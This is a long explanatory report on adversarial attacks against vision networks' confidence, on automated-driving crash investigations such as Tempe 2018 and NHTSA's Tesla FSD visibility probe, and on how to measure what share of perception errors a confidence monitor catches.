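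An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who wants the corridor robot to mistake the nurse for a curtain must also make the network confident in the wrong label. If the logit for "curtain" exceeds the logit for "person" by only 0.1, a two-class network has a confidence of 0.52 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the gap is 5, the confidence is 0.993 and the monitor accepts the answer. An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the answers. Raising it turns existing mistakes into silent failures, and lowering it makes the robot stop for no reason.

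A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Digital attacks change pixel values after the camera has recorded the image. Physical attacks change the scene or the camera, so they must work at different distances, angles and light levels.

### Ten detection methods that failed

Early defences tried to recognise attacked images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They compared attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew how it worked but had no access to the trained version.

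Several methods did badly even against attackers who did not know about them. One that had detected 99 per cent of simple attacks detected only 81 per cent of stronger ones, while raising false alarms on 28 per cent of normal images. Another measured how typical an image's features were of its predicted class, but on CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of the attacked images scored as more typical than the originals.

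The best method, which used the variation between dropout passes, detected 75 per cent of attacks on the digits and 95 per cent of those on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker took it into account, 98 per cent of attacks succeeded. These attacks needed larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10 the changes were about five times as large, but people still could not see them. On the digits, they were close to visible.

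Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to defeat the dropout method failed, and the method still detected 60 per cent of the attacks, but a better attack then defeated it. A defence may survive one informed attack only because that attack was weak.

### What dropout uncertainty detects

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) compared uncertainty measures on photographs of cats and dogs. The attacks were digital and white-box, designed to change the predicted label but not to evade the uncertainty measures. The measures were used to separate attacked images from ordinary and noisy ones.

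Disagreement between dropout passes separated attacked images from the others with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 for the two stronger attacks, but only 0.49 to 0.56 for the weakest. Total entropy had an AUROC of 0.04 to 0.07 for the stronger attacks, because the network was nearly always more certain about the attacked images than about the others. A monitor that flags high entropy would therefore have flagged the wrong images. Flagging unusually low entropy instead would have detected these attacks, but it would also have accepted ordinary mistakes made with low confidence.

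Disagreement is one part of total entropy, so it can't exceed the total. If an attack raises the average probability of the wrong class to 0.999 in a two-class network, total entropy is 0.008 nats, and disagreement is at most that. An attack that makes average confidence very high therefore also leaves almost no disagreement.

Smith and Gal's figures do not clearly support their conclusion that networks with dropout are harder to attack. The two stronger attacks changed about 91 per cent of labels with dropout on during prediction and about 75 per cent with it off. Smith and Gal also found regions where the digit network was confident about meaningless images. Combining several dropout networks removed some of these regions.

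### Wrong confidence with unchanged answers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked only the ranking of predictions by confidence. Their digital attack lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones without changing any predicted label, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it.

The table shows how white-box attacks affect the AURC of ImageNet classifiers, which is the average error rate among accepted predictions. The attack strength is the largest allowed change to a pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

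| Classifier | No attack | Strength 0.0005 | Strength 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| One EfficientNet | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| EfficientNet with adversarial training | 7.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% |

The single ResNet50 was wrong 24 per cent of the time. Ranking its predictions at random would therefore give an AURC of 24 per cent, and the worst possible ranking would give about 58 per cent. The stronger attack came close to the worst case. Almost all of the attacked EfficientNet's most confident 20 per cent of predictions were wrong.

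Ensembles and adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, helped against the weaker attack but hardly against the stronger one. Even the result against the weaker attack may overstate their value. Its strength of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding alone would probably erase most of the attack.

The black-box attackers could see only the target network's labels, so they used ten other ResNet50 networks as a stand-in. At a strength of 0.005, the AURC rose to 43.7 per cent for a ResNet50 but only to 18.5 per cent for an EfficientNet, whose design differed from the stand-in's. Both versions of the attack also require knowing which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks, although a second accurate network could supply approximate answers.

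In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) also changed a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, in both white-box and black-box tests. A small number of queries was enough to distort confidence seriously, and the defences tested had significant limits.

### Lowering uncertainty, including in segmenters

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Ledda, Angioni and colleagues used digital white-box attacks to reduce estimated uncertainty whether the prediction was right or wrong. In one test, they mixed 600 images of known classes with 900 of unknown classes. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates were adequate for a monitor to reject the unknown images. As the attack on the unknown images grew stronger, the monitor began to reject known images before unknown ones.

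Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested and dropout the most robust. At the strongest setting, attacks reduced the variance between five ensemble members to about 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 for a network trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network. The two findings are compatible because Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, and measured how far uncertainty fell rather than how badly the attack damaged the ranking.

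They also attacked a segmenter that used dropout. An attack aimed only at the variance left the edges of objects uncertain. A second attack, which pushed the whole image towards "background", reduced both the variance and the entropy at every pixel. A robot under this attack would miss objects and get no warning from the uncertainty map. The evidence is two example images, which show that this failure is possible but not how reliably an attacker could cause it.

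### Detectors and depth networks on the road

An attacker who hides an object from a detector does not need to attack the detector's confidence separately, because an object with no box gets no confidence score. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a physical test in which researchers filmed a person from an approaching car. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when the sheet carried the attack pattern.

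Physical conditions can greatly weaken such attacks. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested an altered traffic sign on a closed road. The attack hid the sign from YOLOv3 92 per cent of the time in dim light (200 lux) and 31 per cent of the time at 3,000 lux. For Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 88 to 26 per cent. Direct sunlight is many times brighter than 3,000 lux. The researchers recorded the sign with a dashcam in a Tesla and ran the detectors on a separate computer, so the test does not show that the car's own system would have missed it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) notes that earlier physical attacks were generally tried on academic models, which left their effect on commercial systems largely unclear.

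Physical attacks also work on depth networks. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected light onto objects and made parts of them disappear from a single-image network's estimate of the scene. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that its attack caused large errors in stereo networks under every condition tested, both in a simulator and in the real world.

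*DepthVanish* (2025) describes an attack designed to make a stereo network output zero shift between the two images of a nearby surface, which corresponds to an infinite distance. If the network does not output a variance, a monitor has no uncertainty estimate to check.

Adding a second type of sensor does not necessarily remove the problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that blurring the data worsened both detection and depth in every camera-radar model tested, and the errors grew with the strength of the blur.

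### What defences achieve

Uncertainty estimates can still help detect attacks that aren't designed to keep uncertainty low. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) trained a dropout network only on normal laser scans, then added false points to the scans. The researchers spread these points evenly and did not choose them to keep uncertainty low. Uncertainty rose significantly, although the network had never seen such points. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) also presents a way to detect several kinds of attack on segmentation networks without knowing how the attacker made them.

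*AdROD* (2026) looks for traces of a hidden object among the low-confidence boxes that a detector would normally discard. It runs several detectors and measures their disagreement about these boxes. In a test with an attacked stop sign, boxes related to the sign were among those with the most disagreement. A monitor can therefore score these boxes even when the final output contains no sign. The researchers applied the attack digitally to make it as effective as possible.

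Other scores can detect some attacks better than plain confidence does. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) changes how a network encodes its classes. On a segmentation dataset with 150 classes, two of its scores detected one attack and one kind of noise better than entropy or the maximum softmax probability did. One of these scores was unstable for object detection because an image contains far fewer objects than pixels.

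Some defences also hold up against attackers who know about them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that such attackers easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but hardly affected another, PAD. The paper attributes this to PAD's use of the Segment Anything Model, which makes an effective attack hard to find, so a better attack might still succeed. In *SpaNN* (2025), attacks designed to hide from a patch detector lost their effect on the object detector faster than they escaped the patch detector.

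The benefits of adversarial training depend on the attack and the network. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) notes that it can make segmenters more reliable but that a large gap remains. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) studied networks that estimate how much evidence supports each class and should report high uncertainty when there is little. On CIFAR-100, their uncertainty stayed low as an attack grew stronger, unless training penalised evidence for wrong classes. Adversarial training of these networks was sensitive to the size of that penalty and could become ineffective.

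A certified bound gives the most damage that any attack up to a stated size can do, whether or not the attack is already known. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) calculate worst-case bounds on the Brier score and approximate ones on the expected calibration error. *CalCErt* (2026) reports usable bounds for 11 medical image tasks, obtained without retraining the networks.

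*CalCErt* measures the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. If a bound covers sizes up to 0.5, an attacker could change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.0013 each. A printed patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 has a size of 43, far outside the bound. Even for attacks within the bound, the guarantee concerns calibration, and a well-calibrated network can still do badly at giving its wrong predictions lower confidence than its correct ones.

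### Existence and frequency

The successful attacks show that confidently wrong inputs exist very close to ordinary images, but not how often a robot will encounter one when nobody is attacking it. Smith and Gal mention an early suggestion that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, even though a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being rational.

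Suppose that in a simplified network, the logit gap between "person" and "curtain" is 5 and depends equally on all 150,528 pixel values. An attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that favours "curtain", and the gap falls by 10. If random noise changes each value by the same amount, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically changes by 10/√150,528, or about 0.026. Noise would need nearly 200 times its typical effect just to close the gap.

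But natural changes such as fog, shadows or an isolation gown alter many pixels in a coordinated way, unlike random noise, so the example does not show that natural confident errors are rare. Even if confident errors are rare, an attacker can search for a pattern that causes one.

Engineers can instead try to bound how often a network fails on the inputs it is likely to receive. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls this approach practical, but warns that the bounds can be loose and that real conditions do not always match the assumed noise distribution. For the corridor robot, a useful estimate would require data on how often people in gowns, unusual poses and poor light appear in front of the camera.

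## What part has confident misperception played in automated-driving crashes?

Perception errors played a part in several well-documented crashes, but the public record seldom shows whether the software was confident when it made them. For the crashes below, investigators and companies have described the software's labels, predicted paths and timings but have not published its confidence scores, so readers have to infer confidence from how the vehicle behaved.

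That inference is shaky, because a vehicle can drive into an obstacle for several reasons. The perception system may have shown signs of uncertainty that the planner did not use (unused uncertainty), in which case a confidence-based monitor could have raised an alarm. Perception may have been wrong with no sign of uncertainty (a confident error), which the monitor would miss. Or perception may have recognised the hazard and the planner still chose a bad action (a decision error), which gives the monitor nothing to detect.

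### Tempe, 2018: doubt that the planner ignored

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

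| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
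| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software normally predicted an object's movement by combining its past positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded the past positions and started again. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 5 metres, more than the width of a lane, between the second row of the table and the 1.5-second mark. The car's sensors recorded that movement, but the software discarded the record of it at each label change.

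The system could represent uncertainty by labelling an object "other", meaning unknown. But this label made the planner less cautious. It assigned the object no goal, treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The record does not include the software's confidence scores for any of these labels. If it alternated between "vehicle" at 0.51 and "other" at 0.49, a confidence threshold would have caught the problem. But if it scored each label at 0.95 and switched to another a moment later, a monitor would have had to compare frames to detect the inconsistency.

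An alarm based on the changing labels could have come early enough to stop the car. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash and, at roughly 20 metres a second, about 50 metres away at 2.7 seconds. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and build up to that at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. An alarm at 2.7 seconds would therefore have had around 0.4 seconds to take effect. By 1.2 seconds, when the software placed Herzberg in the car's lane, it was too late to stop.

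The NTSB's timeline doesn't show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise, because it covers only one object on one night. If labels for distant objects often alternated like this, the car would have braked constantly. Uber was already worried about false alarms, so it designed the software to hold off braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. The software didn't alert the operator when this pause began. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

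The NTSB blamed the operator, who was looking at her phone, and did not name the perception error as the probable cause. She would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

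After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own assessment, the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Keeping the past positions is a sensible repair that does not depend on confidence scores, since a car can avoid something crossing the road without knowing what it is.

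### Errors that look confident: Cruise and Waymo

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise explained that the car had recognised the bus but predicted its movement from the front section, which the rear section blocked from view. The car braked too late for the rear section directly ahead of it. The error was more in predicting where the bus would go than in identifying it, so even a perfectly calibrated class score for "bus" would have been high.

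Cruise's more serious crash came in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. The software then misclassified the collision as an impact to the car's side and tried to pull over, dragging her along the road. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a side impact, but the planner was using a false description of the scene, like the delivery robot that drives on because its perception system reports a curtain.

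In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions.

The second collision suggests that the error was systematic. The two cars ran the same software and met the same unusual arrangement, so they could make the same mistake, as ensemble members trained on the same data can.

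All three errors look confident because the vehicles acted on a wrong account of the scene. But their behaviour would look the same if the software had reported low confidence and the planner had ignored it, as the Tempe planner ignored "other". Without the confidence scores, confident error is the more natural reading but can't be confirmed.

### Williston, 2016: a truck the car did not act on

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Kendall and Gal think that high uncertainty on the trailer's mistaken label, "sky", might have prevented the crash.

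The NTSB's finding gives less support to that idea. The agency concluded that the car's automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and did not identify this one. The car therefore neither braked nor warned the driver. If the software did not detect the trailer, a monitor would have had no score to check. If it did classify the trailer as sky, its confidence in that label is unknown, so it is unclear whether a confidence threshold would have helped.

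### Recalls that separate perception from decisions

Recall notices can help identify causes because manufacturers have to describe the defect they are correcting. Three notices from 2026 describe different causes for what might look like the same behaviour, a robotaxi driving somewhere it should have avoided.

Zoox recalled vehicles that might not detect heavy smoke, which is a perception failure. If the network treats a smoke-covered road as clear with normal confidence, its uncertainty estimate would also fail to flag the error, but the defect description doesn't show how confident the network would be.

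Waymo's notice about construction zones gives two causes for its cars entering them. The software could fail to recognise a zone, or it could give the wrong priority to other considerations when choosing where to drive. A monitor that caught every unrecognised zone would address only the first cause, so a car could still enter a zone it had recognised.

The clearest decision error is in Waymo's recall over flooded roads. The software recognised the hazard and slowed down, but still drove into the water. Its perception was right, so high confidence would have been justified and better calibration would not have stopped the car. Counting this as a perception failure would make confidence-based monitors look worse than they are. The whole vehicle could, however, look safer than it is if the case is recorded as a success for perception.

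### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

The largest investigation into a monitor that failed to warn the driver concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced what it calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver.

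After receiving four crash reports, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 of whether FSD could detect and respond to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 because the investigation now covered newer model years. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

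By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, seven from crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. One of the nine was fatal. Malay Mail reports two injury crashes in addition to the fatal one, but NHTSA's summary lists two injury incidents with one injury and one death in total, so the fatal crash is probably one of the two.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A separate test of camera visibility can in principle warn even when the detector misses a vehicle, but it also failed in these crashes.

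Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. The agency also notes that Tesla publicly claimed in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera's trouble with glare.

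Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. But NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original system and the updated version, and it planned to examine six more recent crashes that may be related.

### Why three in nine is not a catch rate

A catch rate is the share of all dangerous episodes in which the system warns in time, so it can't be calculated from Tesla's figure of three out of nine crashes, though Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* called that figure "a failing grade". NHTSA collected the nine crashes because the warning had failed. When a warning worked and the driver took over, there was usually no crash to report.

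Suppose the old system warned in time in a share c of all dangerous low-visibility episodes. If the update catches a third of the episodes that the old system missed and loses none of its successes, the new catch rate is

c + (1 − c)/3

If the old catch rate, c, was 20 per cent, the new one is 47 per cent, and if c was 98 per cent, the new one is 98.7 per cent. Three in nine fits both cases equally well, because the nine crashes contain no information about c.

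Three in nine is a weak estimate even of how many old misses the update would fix. If the nine crashes were a random sample of misses, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 70 per cent. They were not a random sample, since most misses probably end harmlessly when the driver notices the glare or the road is empty. Tesla also did the analysis itself, and "may have affected" does not mean that the driver would have been warned in time to stop.

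The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If some crashes went unreported, the system failed more often than the nine cases suggest, but the number of times it succeeded would still be unknown.

The figure also excludes false alarms. A system that showed a warning on every drive would have warned before all nine crashes, but drivers would soon have learned to ignore it.

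### What NHTSA asked Tesla to disclose

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to calculate a catch rate for two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). For each, it requested the cut-off that triggers a detection and the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These counts would give a catch rate and a false alarm rate, but only for the images or drives in Tesla's test data, so NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test sets contain. A high catch rate on labelled images would not by itself show that drivers get enough warning, because a correct detection may still come too late.

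Other NHTSA questions could show which kind of error occurred in each crash. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after that it disengages. Late recognition would mean the monitor missed the problem, while a late alert after early recognition would mean the car had useful information that it did not pass on promptly. For every crash, NHTSA also wants a count of alerts about degraded visibility, including "non-driver facing" ones. Those hidden from the driver would be a form of unused uncertainty, though the question does not establish that any occurred.

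NHTSA asks Tesla for the threshold "on the confidence value" that triggers each driver alert. Tesla has a reason not to set these thresholds too cautiously, because needless alerts and braking annoy drivers. The agency wants details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary slowing in poor visibility, and of any real detections lost as a result. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, which matters because even a timely alert does little good if the driver doesn't notice it.

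Based on the reported circumstances, NHTSA thinks drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether a series of public statements match what FSD can do, including Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 questions, and the agency agreed. That moved the deadline to 23 September for the questions on individual crashes, alert thresholds and reductions in false detections. The answer about the four counts for the two failsafe systems was still due on 12 August. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, so the public may never see the counts even if the agency has them.

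The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The article also describes a crash on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash cannot yet count as an example of a perception error.

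In November, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). They question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. To show whether perception was confidently wrong in such a crash, investigators would need to publish a timeline like the one from Tempe and add the confidence score for each label.

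## What fraction of safety-relevant perception errors can a confidence monitor catch?

Published measurements of the share of perception errors that a monitor catches range from about 2 per cent to 100 per cent. They differ so much mainly because researchers count different errors and accept different numbers of false alarms. For a robot or vehicle, the useful quantity is

catch fraction = harmful errors flagged in time to act / all errors that could cause harm

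at a stated alarm rate. Without the alarm rate the question has no answer, because a monitor that always raises an alarm catches every error. Something like this happened when Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. One monitor checked simple image statistics such as brightness. Under the strongest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The monitor caught all of these errors, but only because it flagged every image.

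Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the car's speed and how long the monitor takes to react. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes a perception system that runs at 10 frames a second and stops detecting an object. If the monitor takes too long to detect the failure, even full braking cannot prevent a collision. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 2 metres during each frame of delay.

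*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, or four frames. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. A confidence monitor that needs several frames of evidence may raise its alarm too late to help.

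### The ceiling for a calibrated network

If a network is calibrated, an output with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c. Adding up 1 − c over a group of outputs therefore gives the expected number of errors in the group. A monitor that flags everything with confidence of t or less misses the errors above t, so

missed share = Σ (1 − c) over outputs with c above t / Σ (1 − c) over all outputs

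The catch fraction is one minus this share. Suppose the corridor robot's network produces 1,000 outputs at three levels of confidence, and the monitor's threshold is 0.9.

| Confidence | Outputs | Expected errors | Errors after a shift | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 9 | 45 | No |
| 0.80 | 80 | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| None (missed objects) | 0 | 15 | 15 | No |

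If we exclude missed objects, the monitor flags 100 outputs and catches 26 of the 35 errors, or 74 per cent. The other 74 alarms are false. No rule that uses only the confidence can catch more errors on average with 100 alarms, because it would have to replace an output with at least a 20 per cent chance of being wrong with one that has a 1 per cent chance. Catching 95 per cent of the errors would take 825 alarms, since each extra hundred catches only one more error.

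Suppose a distribution shift cuts accuracy in the top group from 0.99 to 0.95 while its confidence stays the same. The monitor still catches 26 errors, but there are now 71, so the catch fraction falls to 37 per cent. The number of alarms does not change, so engineers cannot use it to detect the problem. They can calculate the formula from recorded confidence scores without labels, but it would still give 74 per cent.

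Including the 15 missed objects, which have no score, lowers the catch fraction to 26 of 50 errors (52 per cent) before the shift and 26 of 86 (30 per cent) after it.

Even the figure of 52 per cent is little guide to harm. If only 10 of the 50 errors were dangerous, all 10 could be among the 26 that the monitor caught or among the 24 that it missed, so the catch fraction for dangerous errors could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

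### Inputs that no score can separate

A monitor that computes its score only from the network's output must give the same score to any two inputs with the same output. Suppose 1,000 images produce "curtain" with a confidence of 0.991, and nine of them show a nurse. A threshold on the monitor's score will flag all 1,000 images or none. Flagging a random tenth of them instead would catch 0.9 of the nine nurse images on average and raise about 99 false alarms.

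Checking the network's internal features can help if they differ between inputs that produce similar outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the features the network normally relies on are absent, because an image can look valid and produce a confident output without activating them. But feature collapse limits this approach too.

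A different limit applies to detecting unknown objects. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that in several settings no training procedure can get close to the best possible detector, however many examples it is given.

One difficulty is that the best detector depends on which unknown objects the robot will meet, and its training images contain none of them. Suppose 1 per cent of the curtains in those images are grey. In one building, the only unknown objects are yellow cleaning machines, so the best detector accepts grey shapes. In another, the unknown objects are covered laundry cages that look just like grey curtains and greatly outnumber them, so the best detector rejects grey shapes. The training images are identical in both cases, so no training procedure can produce the best detector for both buildings from them.

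Fang and colleagues add that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. If engineers can rule out unknown objects that look like known ones, for example, this conflict disappears. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also find the earlier theory too pessimistic. That theory requires one number of training examples that is enough in every permitted case. When they let the number depend on the case, several of the negative results became positive. But a robotics team that doesn't know which unknown objects it will meet may not know how many examples it needs.

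The catch fraction is hard to measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers have no representative sample of the inputs outside a system's intended use. They can measure a detector's false alarm rate and compare the detector with others on chosen datasets, but they can't measure its absolute detection rate.

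Checks on a known condition are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, a system is meant for use only in Germany, and driving abroad accounts for half of its out-of-scope cases. A check that detects 99 per cent of the cases abroad therefore catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5 per cent, of all out-of-scope cases. This calculation requires knowing what share of out-of-scope cases occur abroad.

### Catching errors or catching unfamiliar inputs

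Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it rejects. Researchers often test how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs instead, but a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard as the 2022 paper.

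To show the difference, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the correct labels. They tested two network designs on three familiar image collections, each combined with nine unfamiliar sets containing new classes, changes such as blur, or adversarial attacks. For new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share under blur and similar changes, and under attacks.

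Their accuracy figures for brightened CIFAR-10 images show how much a detector's measured performance depends on the test set. The network classified 93.7 per cent of the original images correctly, 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of 2 and 55.2 per cent at a factor of 3. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, and the detector flags exactly the brightened ones. At a factor of 2, it catches 76 per cent of the network's errors, and 20 per cent of the images it flags are misclassified. At a factor of 3, it catches 88 per cent of the errors, and 45 per cent of the flagged images are misclassified. The detector identifies the brightened images perfectly in both cases, so its scores differ only because the network misclassifies more of them at a factor of 3.

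Guérin and colleagues also tested real monitors, including one that draws boxes around the training images' features and flags any new image whose features fall outside them. Across all 54 combinations, it caught 75 per cent of errors on average, and 68 per cent of its alarms were correct. When they left out the training images that the network had misclassified, the boxes became tighter and the catch rate rose to 77 per cent. Many of the test images were new, altered or attacked, so errors were far more common than in most robots' work, and an alarm was therefore more likely to be correct.

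### Setting the price of an alarm in advance

*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which engineers first set a limit on the share of correct boxes they will accept losing, such as 5 per cent. The method then finds the threshold that removes the most false boxes within that limit. A box is false if its class is wrong or it overlaps the true box too little.

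Their score is a weighted sum of the entropy of the class probabilities and the predicted uncertainty in the box's position. Before they calibrated the uncertainties and divided the position uncertainty by the size of the box, a 5 per cent budget removed at most 15 per cent of false boxes on KITTI and 2 per cent on BDD100K. The final version removed about 72 per cent and 38 per cent, respectively. On CODA, a collection of unusual road situations, it removed 44 to 46 per cent. Position uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout added almost nothing, and the dropout passes made the detector about five times slower.

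Alarms were more often correct on BDD100K, even though the catch rate was higher on KITTI. The detector produced about 2 false boxes for every 100 correct ones on KITTI, compared with 31 on BDD100K. For every 1,000 correct boxes, each dataset's threshold would therefore remove roughly 50 correct boxes, along with roughly 14 false ones on KITTI and 120 on BDD100K.

Cutting the permitted loss of correct boxes from 5 to 2 per cent roughly halved the number of false boxes removed.

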